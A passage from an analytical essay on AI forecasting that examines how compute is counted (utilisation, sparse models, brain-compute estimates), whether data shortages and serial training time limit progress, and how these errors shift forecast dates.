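Utilisation affects how many operations a dollar buys, but not C = 6ND, which counts the operations the model requires. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a forum comment, lists utilisation of 30% for a system from 2019, 46% for Google's PaLM in 2022, 55% for a 2024 system and 39% for Meta's Llama 4 in 2025.

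Some recent runs do worse. *BaGuaLu-2* (2026), which describes software for training on up to 12,288 chips, reports an average of 32.9%. The AI company Reflection reached only 21% when pretraining its model Beam, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that a job can also run two to three times slower if it is scattered at random across a 512-chip cluster.

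### Memory and sparse models

Memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can fetch stored numbers, matters most when a model is running. To write each new token, the chip has to read the model's active parameters from memory, and it may do little arithmetic with them. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) notes that such a chip can look busy while its utilisation drops.

Forecasters often treat a FLOP as worth the same on every chip. *Compute Forecast* (Dean 2025), part of the *AI 2027* scenario, converts every chip into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s based on its processing speed. *The Case for More Fine-Grained Tracking of Compute for AI* objects that such measures record theoretical maximums and are a poor way to compare different types of chip. The gap between measured computing power and useful capacity can be substantial. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the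 world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6-fold.

Mixture-of-experts models make it unclear which parameters to count when estimating training compute. Beam has 501 billion parameters but uses 23.4 billion per token, and it trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. The formula 6ND (six times parameters times training tokens) gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP with only the active parameters and 7.2 × 10^25, about 21 times as much, with all of them. The smaller figure is the right count of operations, but the idle parameters still cost money because chips have to store and update them.

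Tao, Bhagia and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI report in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) that training slowed as they added experts, even though the useful work per token barely changed. To fit larger models into memory, they discarded intermediate results and recalculated them later. In a controlled test, this reduced peak memory by about a quarter and training speed by about a fifth. So even if a sparse model needs half the FLOP of a dense one to reach the same quality, it may save less than half the chip time.

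### Compute outside pretraining

A count of pretraining FLOP can miss most of the computation used to train a model. After pretraining, Reflection trained Beam with reinforcement learning for four weeks on 10,500 chips. Each chip can do about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second at 16 bits, so at full speed they could have done 6 × 10^25 FLOP, 19 times the pretraining total. The actual amount would have been much lower, because much of the work was generating answers to learn from. But even at 5% utilisation, the chips would have done about as much computation as was used in pretraining.

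Experiments use more compute than final training runs. Epoch AI estimates that final runs took about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research compute and 23% of MiniMax's. Experiments also tend to run at lower utilisation, because jobs fail and chips sit idle between them. Equal research budgets could therefore pay for final runs of quite different sizes.

### Neurons and FLOP

The factors so far can all be measured on real machines, but nobody can measure how many FLOP a brain performs, because neurons don't do floating-point arithmetic. Researchers instead ask how many FLOP would be enough to do what the brain does. Joseph Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, consulted more than 30 experts on this, and Cotra drew on the results for Bio Anchors.

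Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, relies most on counting signals:

FLOP per second = synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike

Multiplying 10^14 to 10^15 synapses by 0.1 to 1 spikes a second and by 1 to 100 FLOP for each spike that reaches a synapse gives an estimate of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. The number of FLOP per spike is the hardest input to estimate. One FLOP is enough to multiply a signal by the strength of a connection, while a hundred would allow for more complicated behaviour.

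Carlsmith checked this range in other ways, such as scaling up from artificial systems that imitate the retina or visual cortex, and calculating the most computation the brain's energy supply could support. He thought 10^15 was more likely than not to be enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that the task needs more than 10^21. He also warned that no single figure is uniquely equivalent to a brain, and that FLOP are often not the bottleneck. For example, one researcher who simulated a brain couldn't store the 10,000 terabytes of connection strengths, so the program had to regenerate the brain's anatomy at every time step.

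In Bio Anchors, uncertainty about the brain's compute produces even greater uncertainty about training compute. A higher brain estimate means a larger model, which also needs more training examples, so training compute rises as the estimate to the power of 1.8. Carlsmith's four orders of magnitude of uncertainty about the brain therefore become 7.2 for training compute. Effective compute would take seven years to grow by that much at the recent rate of 10.7-fold a year, or 13 years at 3.6-fold.

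Yudkowsky thinks the conversion is also biased. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he cites the neuroscientists' rule that, because neurons are slow, anything a brain does on the timescale of perception must take no more than about 100 steps in sequence. The brain makes up for this with huge numbers of neurons working in parallel. A fast serial machine can imitate a parallel one by doing the parallel jobs one after another, but a parallel machine can't speed up a calculation in which each step depends on the last. A billion such steps would take 58 days for neurons working at 200 steps a second, however many there were, and one second for a chip that does a billion steps a second.

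A chip can simulate a noisy, imprecise synapse with little computation, but the brain would need many synapses to add numbers exactly. Yudkowsky concludes that a skilled enough designer could match the brain with fewer operations than the brain uses.

That seems right about what is possible, and it suggests that brain-based requirements are too high. It applies less to current models, which mostly don't exploit the advantage. Beam passes each token through 52 layers in sequence, so a single token gets roughly as many serial steps as the rule allows for an act of perception. Reasoning models use more serial steps, since each token they write can build on the ones before it. Nobody knows how many operations a better design would save, so the size of any overestimate is unknown.

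### Ideas that suit the chips

The kind of chip available can also affect which ideas researchers pursue. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argues that an idea often wins because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is the best one.

Her main example is deep learning. By 1989 researchers had most of the necessary algorithms, but ordinary processors were badly suited to multiplying large matrices. Graphics chips, which companies had developed for video games, were very good at it. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later another team did the same task with two cores and four graphics chips.

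Hooker worried that specialised AI chips would make unconventional ideas even harder to test. Capsule networks, an alternative design for machine vision, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on AI chips. *EvoSkillRec* (2026) measured the speed of a recommendation model whose work is largely looking things up instead of multiplying matrices. The model reached 1.43% of the chips' top speed, about a thirtieth of what a good language-model run gets. An unconventional idea that ran this slowly would have to use a thirtieth of the FLOP to take the same amount of chip time.

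*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same worry about language models. Chips optimised for transformers could lead researchers to neglect diffusion models for text, which might be better in the long run. However, *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) argues that researchers can influence hardware too, by writing algorithms for chips that companies haven't widely released yet.

The record since then supports both. Sparse models fitted the existing training systems poorly but spread anyway, because engineers rewrote the software. But they are still mostly matrix multiplication, so they are a fairly easy case. As Hooker concedes, it's hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on other hardware.

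Measured algorithmic progress therefore partly reflects how well methods suit current chips. A brain-like algorithm of the kind Byrnes expects might need very few FLOP and still run badly on data-centre graphics chips.

### A critique of thresholds

Governments have used FLOP totals to decide which models need extra scrutiny. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and a US executive order, since revoked, set one at 10^26. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argues that such rules are likely to fail because the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. The rules didn't specify how to count sparse models, or several models working together. They also ignored techniques applied after training, which by one estimate can improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20.

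She also points to small models that beat much larger ones. Llama 3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters. But training compute also depends on the amount of training data. Falcon trained on 3.5 trillion tokens and Llama on about 15 trillion, so Falcon used only about five times as many FLOP. BLOOM, which she also cites as oversized, has 176 billion parameters but trained on so little text that it used about half as many FLOP as Llama 3 8B. These cases are good evidence against judging a model by its size, but weaker evidence against judging it by its training compute.

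Later work partly supports Hooker. Mertens and colleagues found that compute explains much less away from the frontier than at it. Hooker returned to the theme in *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, and Dubach (2026), in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, took that essay as a sign that the age of brute-force scaling may be ending. That conclusion looks premature, since Epoch AI still estimated in November 2026 that frontier training compute had grown fivefold a year since 2020.

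Her critique is a stronger objection to legal compute thresholds than to forecasts, because a tenfold difference in what a FLOP is worth can leave a dangerous model below the threshold but may shift a forecast by only a year.

### When the conversion factor matters

Defenders of compute-based forecasts rely on this tolerance for error. Astral Codex Ten points out that Bio Anchors had to cross about twelve orders of magnitude, so even the choice between its time-horizon anchors makes little difference compared with the growth rate. As with an error in the compute requirement, being wrong by a factor f when effective compute grows g-fold a year moves the date by

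log(f) / log(g) years

| Source of error | Factor | Shift at 10.7-fold growth | Shift at 3.6-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of 4-bit against 16-bit training | 1.59 | 0.2 years | 0.4 years |
| Utilisation of 55% against 21% | 2.6 | 0.4 years | 0.8 years |
| Any tenfold error | 10 | 1.0 years | 1.8 years |
| All of Beam's parameters against the active ones | 21 | 1.3 years | 2.4 years |
| Carlsmith's range, carried through Bio Anchors | 16 million | 7.0 years | 12.9 years |

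For a forecast that spans decades, the reply is convincing for every row except the last. Precision and utilisation together make a factor of about four, or seven months of growth at the faster rate. The reply is less convincing for someone trying to choose between 2027 and 2028. It is also weaker if growth slows. At 1.8-fold a year, the rate Cotra expected once spending reached its ceiling, a tenfold error shifts the forecast by almost four years.

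The brain estimate is different because nobody can narrow it down by running a test. If the true figure were 10^21 instead of 10^15, the training requirement would rise by 10.8 orders of magnitude, and the date would be more than ten years later even at the faster rate.

A factor that keeps changing also acts like an error in the growth rate. If recent growth rates continued, capacity for running AI agents would increase a thousandfold in 4.5 years, but a forecaster who counted only 8-bit FLOP would expect this to take 7.2 years. The error would double for a millionfold increase. However, Epoch AI expects the faster growth to slow.

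Some of these changes don't distort forecasts, because forecasters already measure them as part of another trend. They count sparse models as algorithmic progress and can count faster number formats in the price of a FLOP. Reinforcement learning is harder to account for. A forecaster who counts only pretraining compute would attribute the gains from reinforcement learning to better methods, and would expect them to continue at the same rate even after developers had no more compute to shift into it.

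## Whether a shortage of data can be counted as extra compute

Bio Anchors counts a need for data as a need for compute and sets no separate limit on the supply of data. The number of training examples and the horizon length only multiply the FLOP that Cotra expects training to use. If a task needs more data, the forecast date moves later, to when somebody can pay for the extra compute.

Horizon length, the time it takes to get useful feedback, varies enormously between tasks. A model predicting text gets feedback from the next word, while a model learning to run a company might not get feedback on whether a decision was good for years.

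One of Cotra's examples is a model that learns an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. People need hours to play a new game well, so Cotra set the horizon at one hour. A model with 3 billion parameters, somewhere between a bee's brain and a mouse's, would need about 65 billion of those hours:

3,600 seconds × 10^11 FLOP per second × 6.5 × 10^10 examples ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP

This would have cost about $200 million in 2020. It also comes to more than seven million years of play, but that is no obstacle if the games run in a simulator, because more compute can then generate more data. DeepMind had already trained AlphaStar on 400,000 years of StarCraft.

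Cotra thought AI had made little progress on this kind of learning because models were too small and horizons too short, "assuming that training data is not a bottleneck". That assumption is harder to accept for a brain-sized model, which by the same calculation needs about 650 trillion examples. If each example lasts an hour, the world's entire workforce would need most of a century to supply them. If each lasts a year, they add up to 650 trillion years. Cotra therefore imagined the long-horizon model running much faster than real time, competing with copies of itself in simulated worlds and getting only a tiny proportion of its data from people.

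Cotra also suggested ways to shorten the horizon. People could reward immediate behaviour that usually leads to good results, as parents praise children for doing homework. A model could learn short steps of reasoning and chain them together, which is close to what reasoning models now do. The average horizon also stays fairly low if only a small share of what a model has to learn has a long horizon. If 1% has a horizon of 10,000 steps and the rest has a horizon of one step, the average is about 101 steps.

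### How much text there is

For models that predict text, the horizon is short and the question is whether there is enough to read. Combining C = 6ND with the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives

D = √(20C / 6)

so a hundred times the compute calls for ten times the text.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Tokens needed | Share of usable text |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 18 trillion | 5% |
| 10^28 | 180 trillion | 46% |
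| 5 × 10^28 | 410 trillion | about all of it |
| 10^30 | 1,800 trillion | 4.6 times as much as exists |

The last column uses an estimate that Villalobos, Ho and colleagues made in *Will we run out of data?* (2022) and later updated. They estimated that the part of the web that search engines index held 510 trillion tokens in 2024, with a plausible range of 130 to 2,100 trillion. After discarding poor text and allowing for several training passes over the rest, they estimated a usable supply of around 400 trillion. They expected developers to reach this limit between 2026 and 2032. Images and video might add the equivalent of another 1,650 trillion tokens.

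Developers reach the limit sooner if they train small models for much longer than the Chinchilla rule suggests, as Meta did with Llama 3. At 2,000 tokens per parameter, a run needs ten times as much text as one that follows the rule with the same compute, and a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would use up the whole supply. Developers could go back to larger models trained on less text, but each use would cost them more.

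### What extra compute can replace

A developer who runs short of text can train a bigger model on what there is. The scaling law L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b shows what this costs. Suppose that both exponents are 0.35, which is close to the fitted values, and that the developer would have divided compute between model and text in the best way. To reach the same loss with less text, the developer needs:

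| Text available | Model size | Training compute | Delay if compute grows 3.6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 2.5 times | 1.25 times | 0.2 years |
| One quarter | 16 times | 4 times | 1.1 years |
| One sixth | 360 times | 60 times | 3.2 years |
| One seventh | 42,000 times | 6,000 times | 6.8 years |
| Less than 14% | no size is enough | no amount is enough | never |

Bio Anchors treats a shortage of data as extra compute, which works well when the shortage is mild. With 400 trillion tokens instead of 1,800 trillion, a developer could match the 10^30 FLOP run by using about seven times the compute, a delay of a year and a half. But with 400 trillion tokens, no amount of compute could match a run of more than about 2.5 × 10^30 FLOP with enough data, because the data term in the loss, B/D^b, would by itself be too large, and a bigger model doesn't reduce it.

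These figures assume fixed methods, but developers can get more out of the same text in several ways. The simplest is to train on it for more than one epoch, or full pass. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) reported worthwhile gains up to about 16 epochs, after which returns fell very fast.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared models trained on repeated text with models of the same size trained on fresh text. The models had 23 to 361 million parameters and trained for up to 16 epochs. A token's second appearance was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh token. The average value of all the repeats fell to a half after roughly

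2.7 × (tokens per parameter)^0.24

epochs, which is 5.5 under the Chinchilla rule. By then the developer has the equivalent of 1 + (0.5 × 4.5), or 3.25, times the original text. Villalobos and colleagues had already allowed for a gain of up to fivefold from repetition, so it can't stretch the 400 trillion tokens much further.

When the amount of unique data is fixed, extra compute eventually makes a model worse. For half a billion tokens of unique text, Chai and Xiong's fitted results put the best model at 164 million parameters, trained for 5.3 epochs. Using more compute than that made the loss worse, whether it went into a larger model or more epochs.

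A better recipe can push that point back. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, fixed the text at 200 million tokens and put no limit on compute. The standard recipe again got worse with too many epochs or parameters. They prevented this by strengthening weight decay, a penalty that keeps parameters small, to up to 30 times its usual level. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models also helped. At its theoretical limit, their best combination matched the standard recipe trained on 5.17 times as much text.

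Kim and colleagues got a 3.75-fold gain in data efficiency in practice, using five models of 1.4 billion parameters each. Training them took at least 7 × 10^19 FLOP, over 5,000 times what the Chinchilla rule prescribes for 200 million tokens. That is very wasteful while fresh text is available, but reasonable when the compute has no better use. If the fivefold gain held for the whole web, 400 trillion tokens could be as useful as 2,000 trillion. However, similar gains have been found only with up to 1.6 billion tokens, so this would mean extrapolating by a factor of 250,000.

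### Text written by models

Developers also have language models rewrite existing documents, for example as tutorials or lists of questions and answers. These rewrites work best when mixed with natural text. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found that, with a large data budget, training on one third rephrased text and two thirds natural text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than training on natural text alone. Rephrased text alone was no faster than natural text, and textbook-style text alone was clearly worse.

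Rewriting also uses compute, which Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, included in the bill:

total FLOP = 6ND + 4MRD

Here M is the number of parameters in the rewriting model and R is the share of the training text that is rewritten. The best R for general web text rose from under 10% at 3 × 10^18 FLOP to 32% at 10^22. In the largest run, a 1.7-billion-parameter model rewrote text for a 22-billion-parameter model, and the extra term was under 2% of the total. The larger model outperformed the rewriting model on 10 of 16 kinds of text, though it was trained with about a tenth as much compute.

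A company at the frontier has no stronger model to rewrite its training text. Roberts and colleagues imitated this situation with 5 billion tokens of natural text and a rewriter the same size as the new model. For a model of 3 billion parameters, natural text alone gave worse results after three epochs, and adding rewrites helped at every budget. At the largest budget, the best mix was 71% rewrites, which adds nearly half to the compute needed for training. Rewrites helped less when the researchers started from a different collection of web text.

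Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, used reinforcement learning to train language models to rewrite text faithfully and to focus on material the new model hadn't yet learned. They trained new models of up to 2 billion parameters on a tenth of the text that the Chinchilla rule calls for. Rewriting made that text worth 3.4 to 5.2 times as much as repeating it did, as measured on nine benchmarks. Some rewrites turned documents into questions and answers, so part of the gain may come from familiarity with test formats.

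These gains come from small models, but several groups have found them, so a sudden halt when web data runs out looks unlikely. However, a faithful rewrite can't contain a skill that was missing from the original.

### Practice instead of text

Reinforcement learning can produce data that nobody has written. The model attempts a task, a program grades the attempt, and the model learns from the grade. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, mastered chess in four hours this way, according to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*. Mathematics is similar when a proof checker can grade the attempts. When a computer can run the task and grade the result, a shortage of data can be counted as a need for more compute.

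For other tasks, somebody has to build the practice environment and the grader. Reed (2026) reports in *The Goodhart Singularity* that at the company Mechanize, one engineer spends a week building an environment that corrects a single observed failure in a leading model. If an engineer-week costs $10,000, $1 billion buys 100,000 environments. AI companies can afford that, but cheaper chips do little to reduce the price. The grader can also be wrong. Reed notes that software maintainers would reject almost half of the code changes that automatic graders accept on one popular benchmark.

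How much 100,000 environments would help depends on how well models generalise from one task to another. Beren Millidge doubts they generalise well enough. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), he argues that covering every human skill with expert demonstrations and hand-built environments would be extremely expensive and slow. The need for so much of this work made him expect AGI slightly later.

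### How much past progress came from data

Millidge mainly argues that better data has contributed far more than most algorithmic improvements, and that analyses based on FLOP don't account for this. If cleaner text lowers the compute needed for a fixed result, the usual measure of algorithmic progress includes that gain as if it came from a better algorithm.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the two. They trained models with different combinations of published model recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10^19 FLOP. They couldn't compare pretraining loss fairly between models trained on different text, so they used ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice.

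Over the six years, better data made training 12.0 times as efficient and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two kinds of improvement hardly depended on each other, and the sum of their effects explained 88% of the variation in scores.

On a logarithmic scale, data supplied about two thirds of the gain. If data also supplied that share of the threefold yearly improvement in methods that forecasters use for the frontier, and data then stopped getting better, methods would improve about 1.5-fold a year. Effective compute would grow 5.2-fold a year instead of 10.7-fold, and a three-year wait would become a little over four years.

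The share at the frontier could be quite different. The largest of these runs used about one thirty-thousandth of GPT-3's compute, and small models benefit most from careful data selection because they have little capacity to spare for low-quality text. Large models can tolerate more of it, and strict filtering would leave so little text that developers would have to repeat it dozens of times.

The experiment probably also undervalues recipes. Patel and Han think recipes helped mainly by keeping training stable as models and clusters grew, which a small run can't show. Their 2019 recipe was GPT-2, already a transformer, so the experiment doesn't capture the switch from LSTMs. They also didn't test synthetic data or reinforcement learning. Their result is good evidence that measured algorithmic progress includes a lot of work on data, but it doesn't show how much of that work is left to do.

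### Davidson's case

Tom Davidson, who built the 2023 model for Open Philanthropy and now works at the research group Forethought, thinks data shortages will slow AI progress without stopping it. *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) covers three stages of that progress. Davidson concedes most about the effect of data shortages in the first stage, in which AI catches up with human AI researchers. Limited data is already reducing the gains from larger pretraining runs, and AI has few examples of good research judgement to learn from. He thinks this could cause a significant delay.

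In the second stage, AI improves its own software. Davidson says this doesn't require a growing supply of data, because better software gets the same ability from less compute and less data, and because researchers can reuse the same data in each experiment. But he expects that AI won't be able to copy better work from human experts once it has surpassed them, and that it will have to master methods it has just invented without the many tutorials and code that taught it about existing ones.

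Davidson expects these delays to lengthen each step by about the same proportion. If three successive steps would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months, a 50% penalty makes them 18, 9 and 4.5 months, and progress still accelerates. He would be surprised if the whole process took more than twice as long. But this depends on the penalty staying roughly constant. If the steps instead took 1.5, 3 and 6 times as long as they would have, each would last 18 months and progress would not accelerate.

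In the third stage, AI learns the rest of the economy's jobs. Davidson expects AI researchers to have found a learning algorithm at least as efficient as a person's by then. A thousand people in each job could record their screens and wear cameras, which would produce about 300 years of experience in four months. Companies might refuse to share such data with an AI developer that also serves their competitors, but he thinks exclusive agreements could solve this. He guesses that AI would learn most work in competitive industries within a year.

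### Tasks that leave no record

Reed thinks the data for most valuable tasks doesn't exist. The web contains plenty of advice about raising money or negotiating, but almost no step-by-step records of people doing either. Programming is unusual because the code is itself the work. Improving sample efficiency, which is how much a system learns from each example, doesn't help if there are no examples.

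Simulation may not supply the missing data either. A human or AI researcher in a data centre can't easily check whether a simulated customer behaves like a real one, and some of the information doesn't exist until real people have to make a choice. (Slow physical experiments raise a similar problem in science.) Reed therefore expects AI to acquire most skills through years of use across the economy, even after it has automated AI research.

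Davidson's recordings would solve part of this problem. Many office jobs leave no public record only because nobody has made one, and a few months of filming would provide it. If AI could learn from as few examples as a person does, Reed's gap would close quickly for those jobs.

Data on long tasks is much harder to collect. Filming a thousand people for four months would not capture a single two-year project from start to finish, and neither would filming a million. Companies have documents from old projects, but these mostly show what people decided, not what they noticed or ruled out. A manager who sensibly leaves a problem alone may leave nothing to record. Bio Anchors treats a longer horizon as requiring more compute, but without a good simulator it also requires more calendar time, which more chips cannot shorten.

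Davidson replies that a good learning algorithm carries over to new fields even when a trained model doesn't. AlphaZero's method worked for both chess and Go, and the transformer spread from text to images and sound. But those systems needed huge amounts of fresh data in each new field, so they are evidence that methods transfer, but not that those methods can work with little data. Humans show that efficient learning is possible, and Forethought is right to give that a lot of weight, but the human example doesn't show how soon automated researchers would discover how to do it.

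This dispute has little bearing on the AI Futures Project's 2027 forecast, because that forecast is about AI research, and companies can record their own research work and test the results. It matters more for transformative AI. To change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, AI would probably have to do many jobs that nobody has yet recorded.

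## Whether serial time and real-world experiments limit progress

Recording a two-year project takes two years, however many chips the developer owns, and a compute total doesn't include that wait. A thousand chips running for 100 days perform the same number of operations as 100,000 chips running for one day, so their FLOP counts are equal. But the job can finish in one day only if it divides into 100,000 pieces that can run at the same time. If it doesn't, doubling the number of chips won't halve the time.

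Faster growth in effective compute makes an error in the compute requirement matter less to a forecast, but it does not shorten these delays, such as the four years a clinical trial might take.

### Steps that have to follow one another

To train a model, a developer feeds it a batch of text, works out from the whole batch how each parameter should change, makes the changes, and moves on to the next batch. Each step starts from the parameters that the last one produced, so the steps can't run side by side. The length of the run is

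time = (tokens / tokens per batch) × time per step

Suppose a developer trains on 180 trillion tokens, the amount the Chinchilla rule gives for about 10^28 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* uses batches of 60 million tokens, the speculated batch size for GPT-4. At that size, the run takes 3 million steps, or 104 days at 3 seconds a step. (Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 6 seconds a step.) Training on ten times as many tokens would take nearly three years, even if the developer bought enough chips to keep each step at 3 seconds for a larger model.

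Bigger batches mean fewer steps, but only up to a point. A batch is a sample that tells the developer which way to adjust the model, and once the sample is good enough, enlarging it adds little. The usual formula for this, from 2018, is

(K / K_min − 1)(D / D_min − 1) = 1

where K and D are the steps and tokens needed to reach a given loss, and K_min and D_min are the fewest that could ever be enough. The critical batch size is D_min / K_min. A developer already training at that size who doubles both the chips and the batch finishes only 25% sooner and uses 50% more compute. Ten times the chips saves 45% of the time and uses 5.5 times the compute. No number of chips, used this way, can save more than half.

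The best batch size does grow with the amount of text. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, fitted a scaling law with separate terms for batch size and number of steps, and found that the best batch grows as the number of tokens to the power of 0.57. Other published exponents range from 0.38 to 0.69. They give very different answers for the run with ten times the text:

| Growth of the best batch size | Increase in steps | Length of the run |
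|---|---|---|
| None | 10-fold | 1,040 days |
| tokens^0.38 | 4.1-fold | 430 days |
| tokens^0.57 | 2.7-fold | 280 days |
| tokens^0.69 | 2.1-fold | 210 days |

All of these exponents come from far smaller runs. The critical batch size also rises during training, so developers can start with small batches and enlarge them. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, did this with a 1-billion-parameter model and reached a slightly better loss in 43% fewer steps.

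### The latency limit

More chips can also shorten each step, until signals can't travel between them fast enough. The computation goes through the model's layers in order and then back again, and the chips have to exchange results after each matrix multiplication. In Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, a step can't take less than

4 × layers × delay per exchange

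With 120 layers and a delay of 9 microseconds, this comes to about 4 milliseconds. The 3-second step in the example is 700 times longer, so latency hardly matters for current runs. But if a run must finish within three months and batches stay at 4 million tokens, the largest possible model has about 400 trillion parameters. Training it by the Chinchilla rule takes 2 × 10^31 FLOP, which Epoch calls the latency wall.

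Efficiency drops long before that, because beyond about 2 × 10^28 FLOP in three months, chips spend more time moving data than doing arithmetic. (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, the paper behind the article, put the two limits at 10^28 and 10^31.) A few days before Epoch published, other researchers reported that batches could grow faster than Epoch assumed, which would move the drop in efficiency to around 3 × 10^30. In its study of scaling to 2030, Epoch assumed nine-month training runs and larger batches, and put the wall between 7 × 10^30 and 6 × 10^31, depending on how far signals have to travel. After allowing for uncertainty, it concluded that going past 10^32 would require a different network, faster-growing batches or shallower models.

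These limits matter more for forecasts of late dates than of early ones. Epoch expected power and chip supply to limit training runs to about 2 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030, well below the latency wall, so latency matters little to a forecast of transformative AI in 2028. The largest run in Cotra's projection for 2040 uses 5 × 10^30 FLOP, which is close enough to the wall for latency to matter.

Reinforcement learning on long tasks could run into a time limit sooner. A model can't learn from an attempt until the attempt is over. If each attempt takes a day and the model needs 200 rounds of learning, training takes 200 days, no matter how many copies work at once. Developers can overlap the rounds, but the model then learns from attempts by an older version of itself.

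### How long a run is worth continuing

A developer could accept a three-year run, but would probably lose to a competitor who started later with better chips and methods. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, worked out when this happens. Suppose that what a dollar buys improves at a continuous rate g, and a run has to finish by time T. A run that starts at S achieves an amount proportional to

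e^(gS) × (T − S)

which is largest when T − S = 1/g. The faster things improve, the shorter the best run.

| What improves while the developer waits | g per year | Longest sensible run |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2022 estimate | 0.28 | 3.6 years |
| Chips and methods, 2022 estimates | 0.82 | 1.2 years |
| Chips, methods and budgets, 2022 estimates | 1.85 | 6.5 months |
| Chips and methods, updated estimates | 1.40 | 8.6 months |

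The original headline figure of 14 to 15 months came from the second row. Epoch AI later replaced the old rate of progress, which came from image recognition, with a rate of threefold a year. The last row shows the result, which has a plausible range of 6 to 14 months. In May 2026 Sevilla and colleagues added a case in which the developer's budget grows and it installs new chips during the run. With the 2022 rates, this case gives about 10 months.

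*Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* found that past training runs stayed within all but the shortest of the proposed limits, but that researchers didn't seem to choose run lengths the way the model assumes.

Epoch found that frontier training runs had been getting 1.4 times longer every year and would reach the longest sensible length around May 2027, give or take two years. If runs then stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, effective compute would grow about 7.6-fold a year instead of 10.7-fold, and growth that would have taken three years would take three and a half. Developers could make up the difference by buying more chips. But faster research would shorten the longest sensible run, to under five months if methods improved ninefold a year instead of threefold.

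### Waiting for results

Researchers also often need the result of one experiment before they can choose the next, so the number they can run in sequence each year can limit progress even when compute is plentiful.

Small experiments take hours, but they can mislead. Google's *Determine the number of steps for each training run* advises running many short trials and then a few long ones, and warns that conclusions from short trials may not hold at even 20% of the full length. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* says that promising small-scale results sometimes don't carry over, and describes restarting a run after a trillion tokens. A full-scale test takes weeks or months. Llama 3.1 405B trained for about two months, and pretraining Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 took about three weeks.

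Updates to an existing model can be much quicker. 张 writes in *我们距离RSI还有多远？* that the programming company Cursor tests a new version of its model every five hours and releases it if it has improved. Schulman, Millidge and O'Neill expect the industry's cycle to shrink from about three months to weeks, days and eventually hours. But O'Neill says models begin to lose older abilities after hundreds of small updates, and Millidge says a base model eventually stops improving, so developers have to train a new one.

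Faster researchers can't shorten the part of the cycle that machines spend running the experiment. If that part takes up a share f of the cycle, and AI makes the rest s times faster, the whole cycle speeds up by

1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

Under Amdahl's law, the part of a process that isn't sped up limits how much faster the whole can get. Suppose a research cycle takes four weeks of design and coding and four weeks of training. If AI makes design and coding ten times faster, the cycle shrinks from 8 weeks to 4.4, and the laboratory completes about 12 cycles a year instead of 6 or 7. Even if design and coding were instant, the pace would only double, because training would still take four weeks.

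Anthropic may offer a real example. O'Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, reports that METR found the pace of Anthropic's overall progress had roughly doubled in a year, while staff informally reported a twelvefold gain in productivity. If both figures were right and Amdahl's law were the whole explanation, 45% of the old cycle could not be sped up, and progress could never exceed about 2.2 times its old pace. I wouldn't rely on that ceiling, because the twelvefold figure is anecdotal and easy ideas running out would also produce a gap between productivity and progress. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, compares the situation to Los Alamos, where physicists who thought twice as fast wouldn't have built the atomic bomb in half the time.

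A laboratory can also run more experiments at once, but this is a poor substitute for more cycles when each idea builds on the last. If the value of ideas follows a bell curve, the best of 10 is typically 1.5 standard deviations above average and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 above, so testing a hundred times as many ideas roughly doubles the gain from each cycle.

Choosing experiments better might help more, because it avoids cycles altogether. There is little sign yet that AI is good at this. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that agents spent thousands of dollars on experiments and achieved at most 15% of the gain from a method that people had recently invented. *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (Forethought, 2026) raises another problem, which is that automated researchers limited to small experiments could miss scale-dependent methods.

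Still, these waits haven't stopped progress from speeding up. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already passed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, and notes that simply extrapolating a compounding speed-up leads to superintelligence within a year. A fixed delay per cycle is a reason to doubt that extrapolation, but not to expect the present pace to fall.

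### The speed of the world

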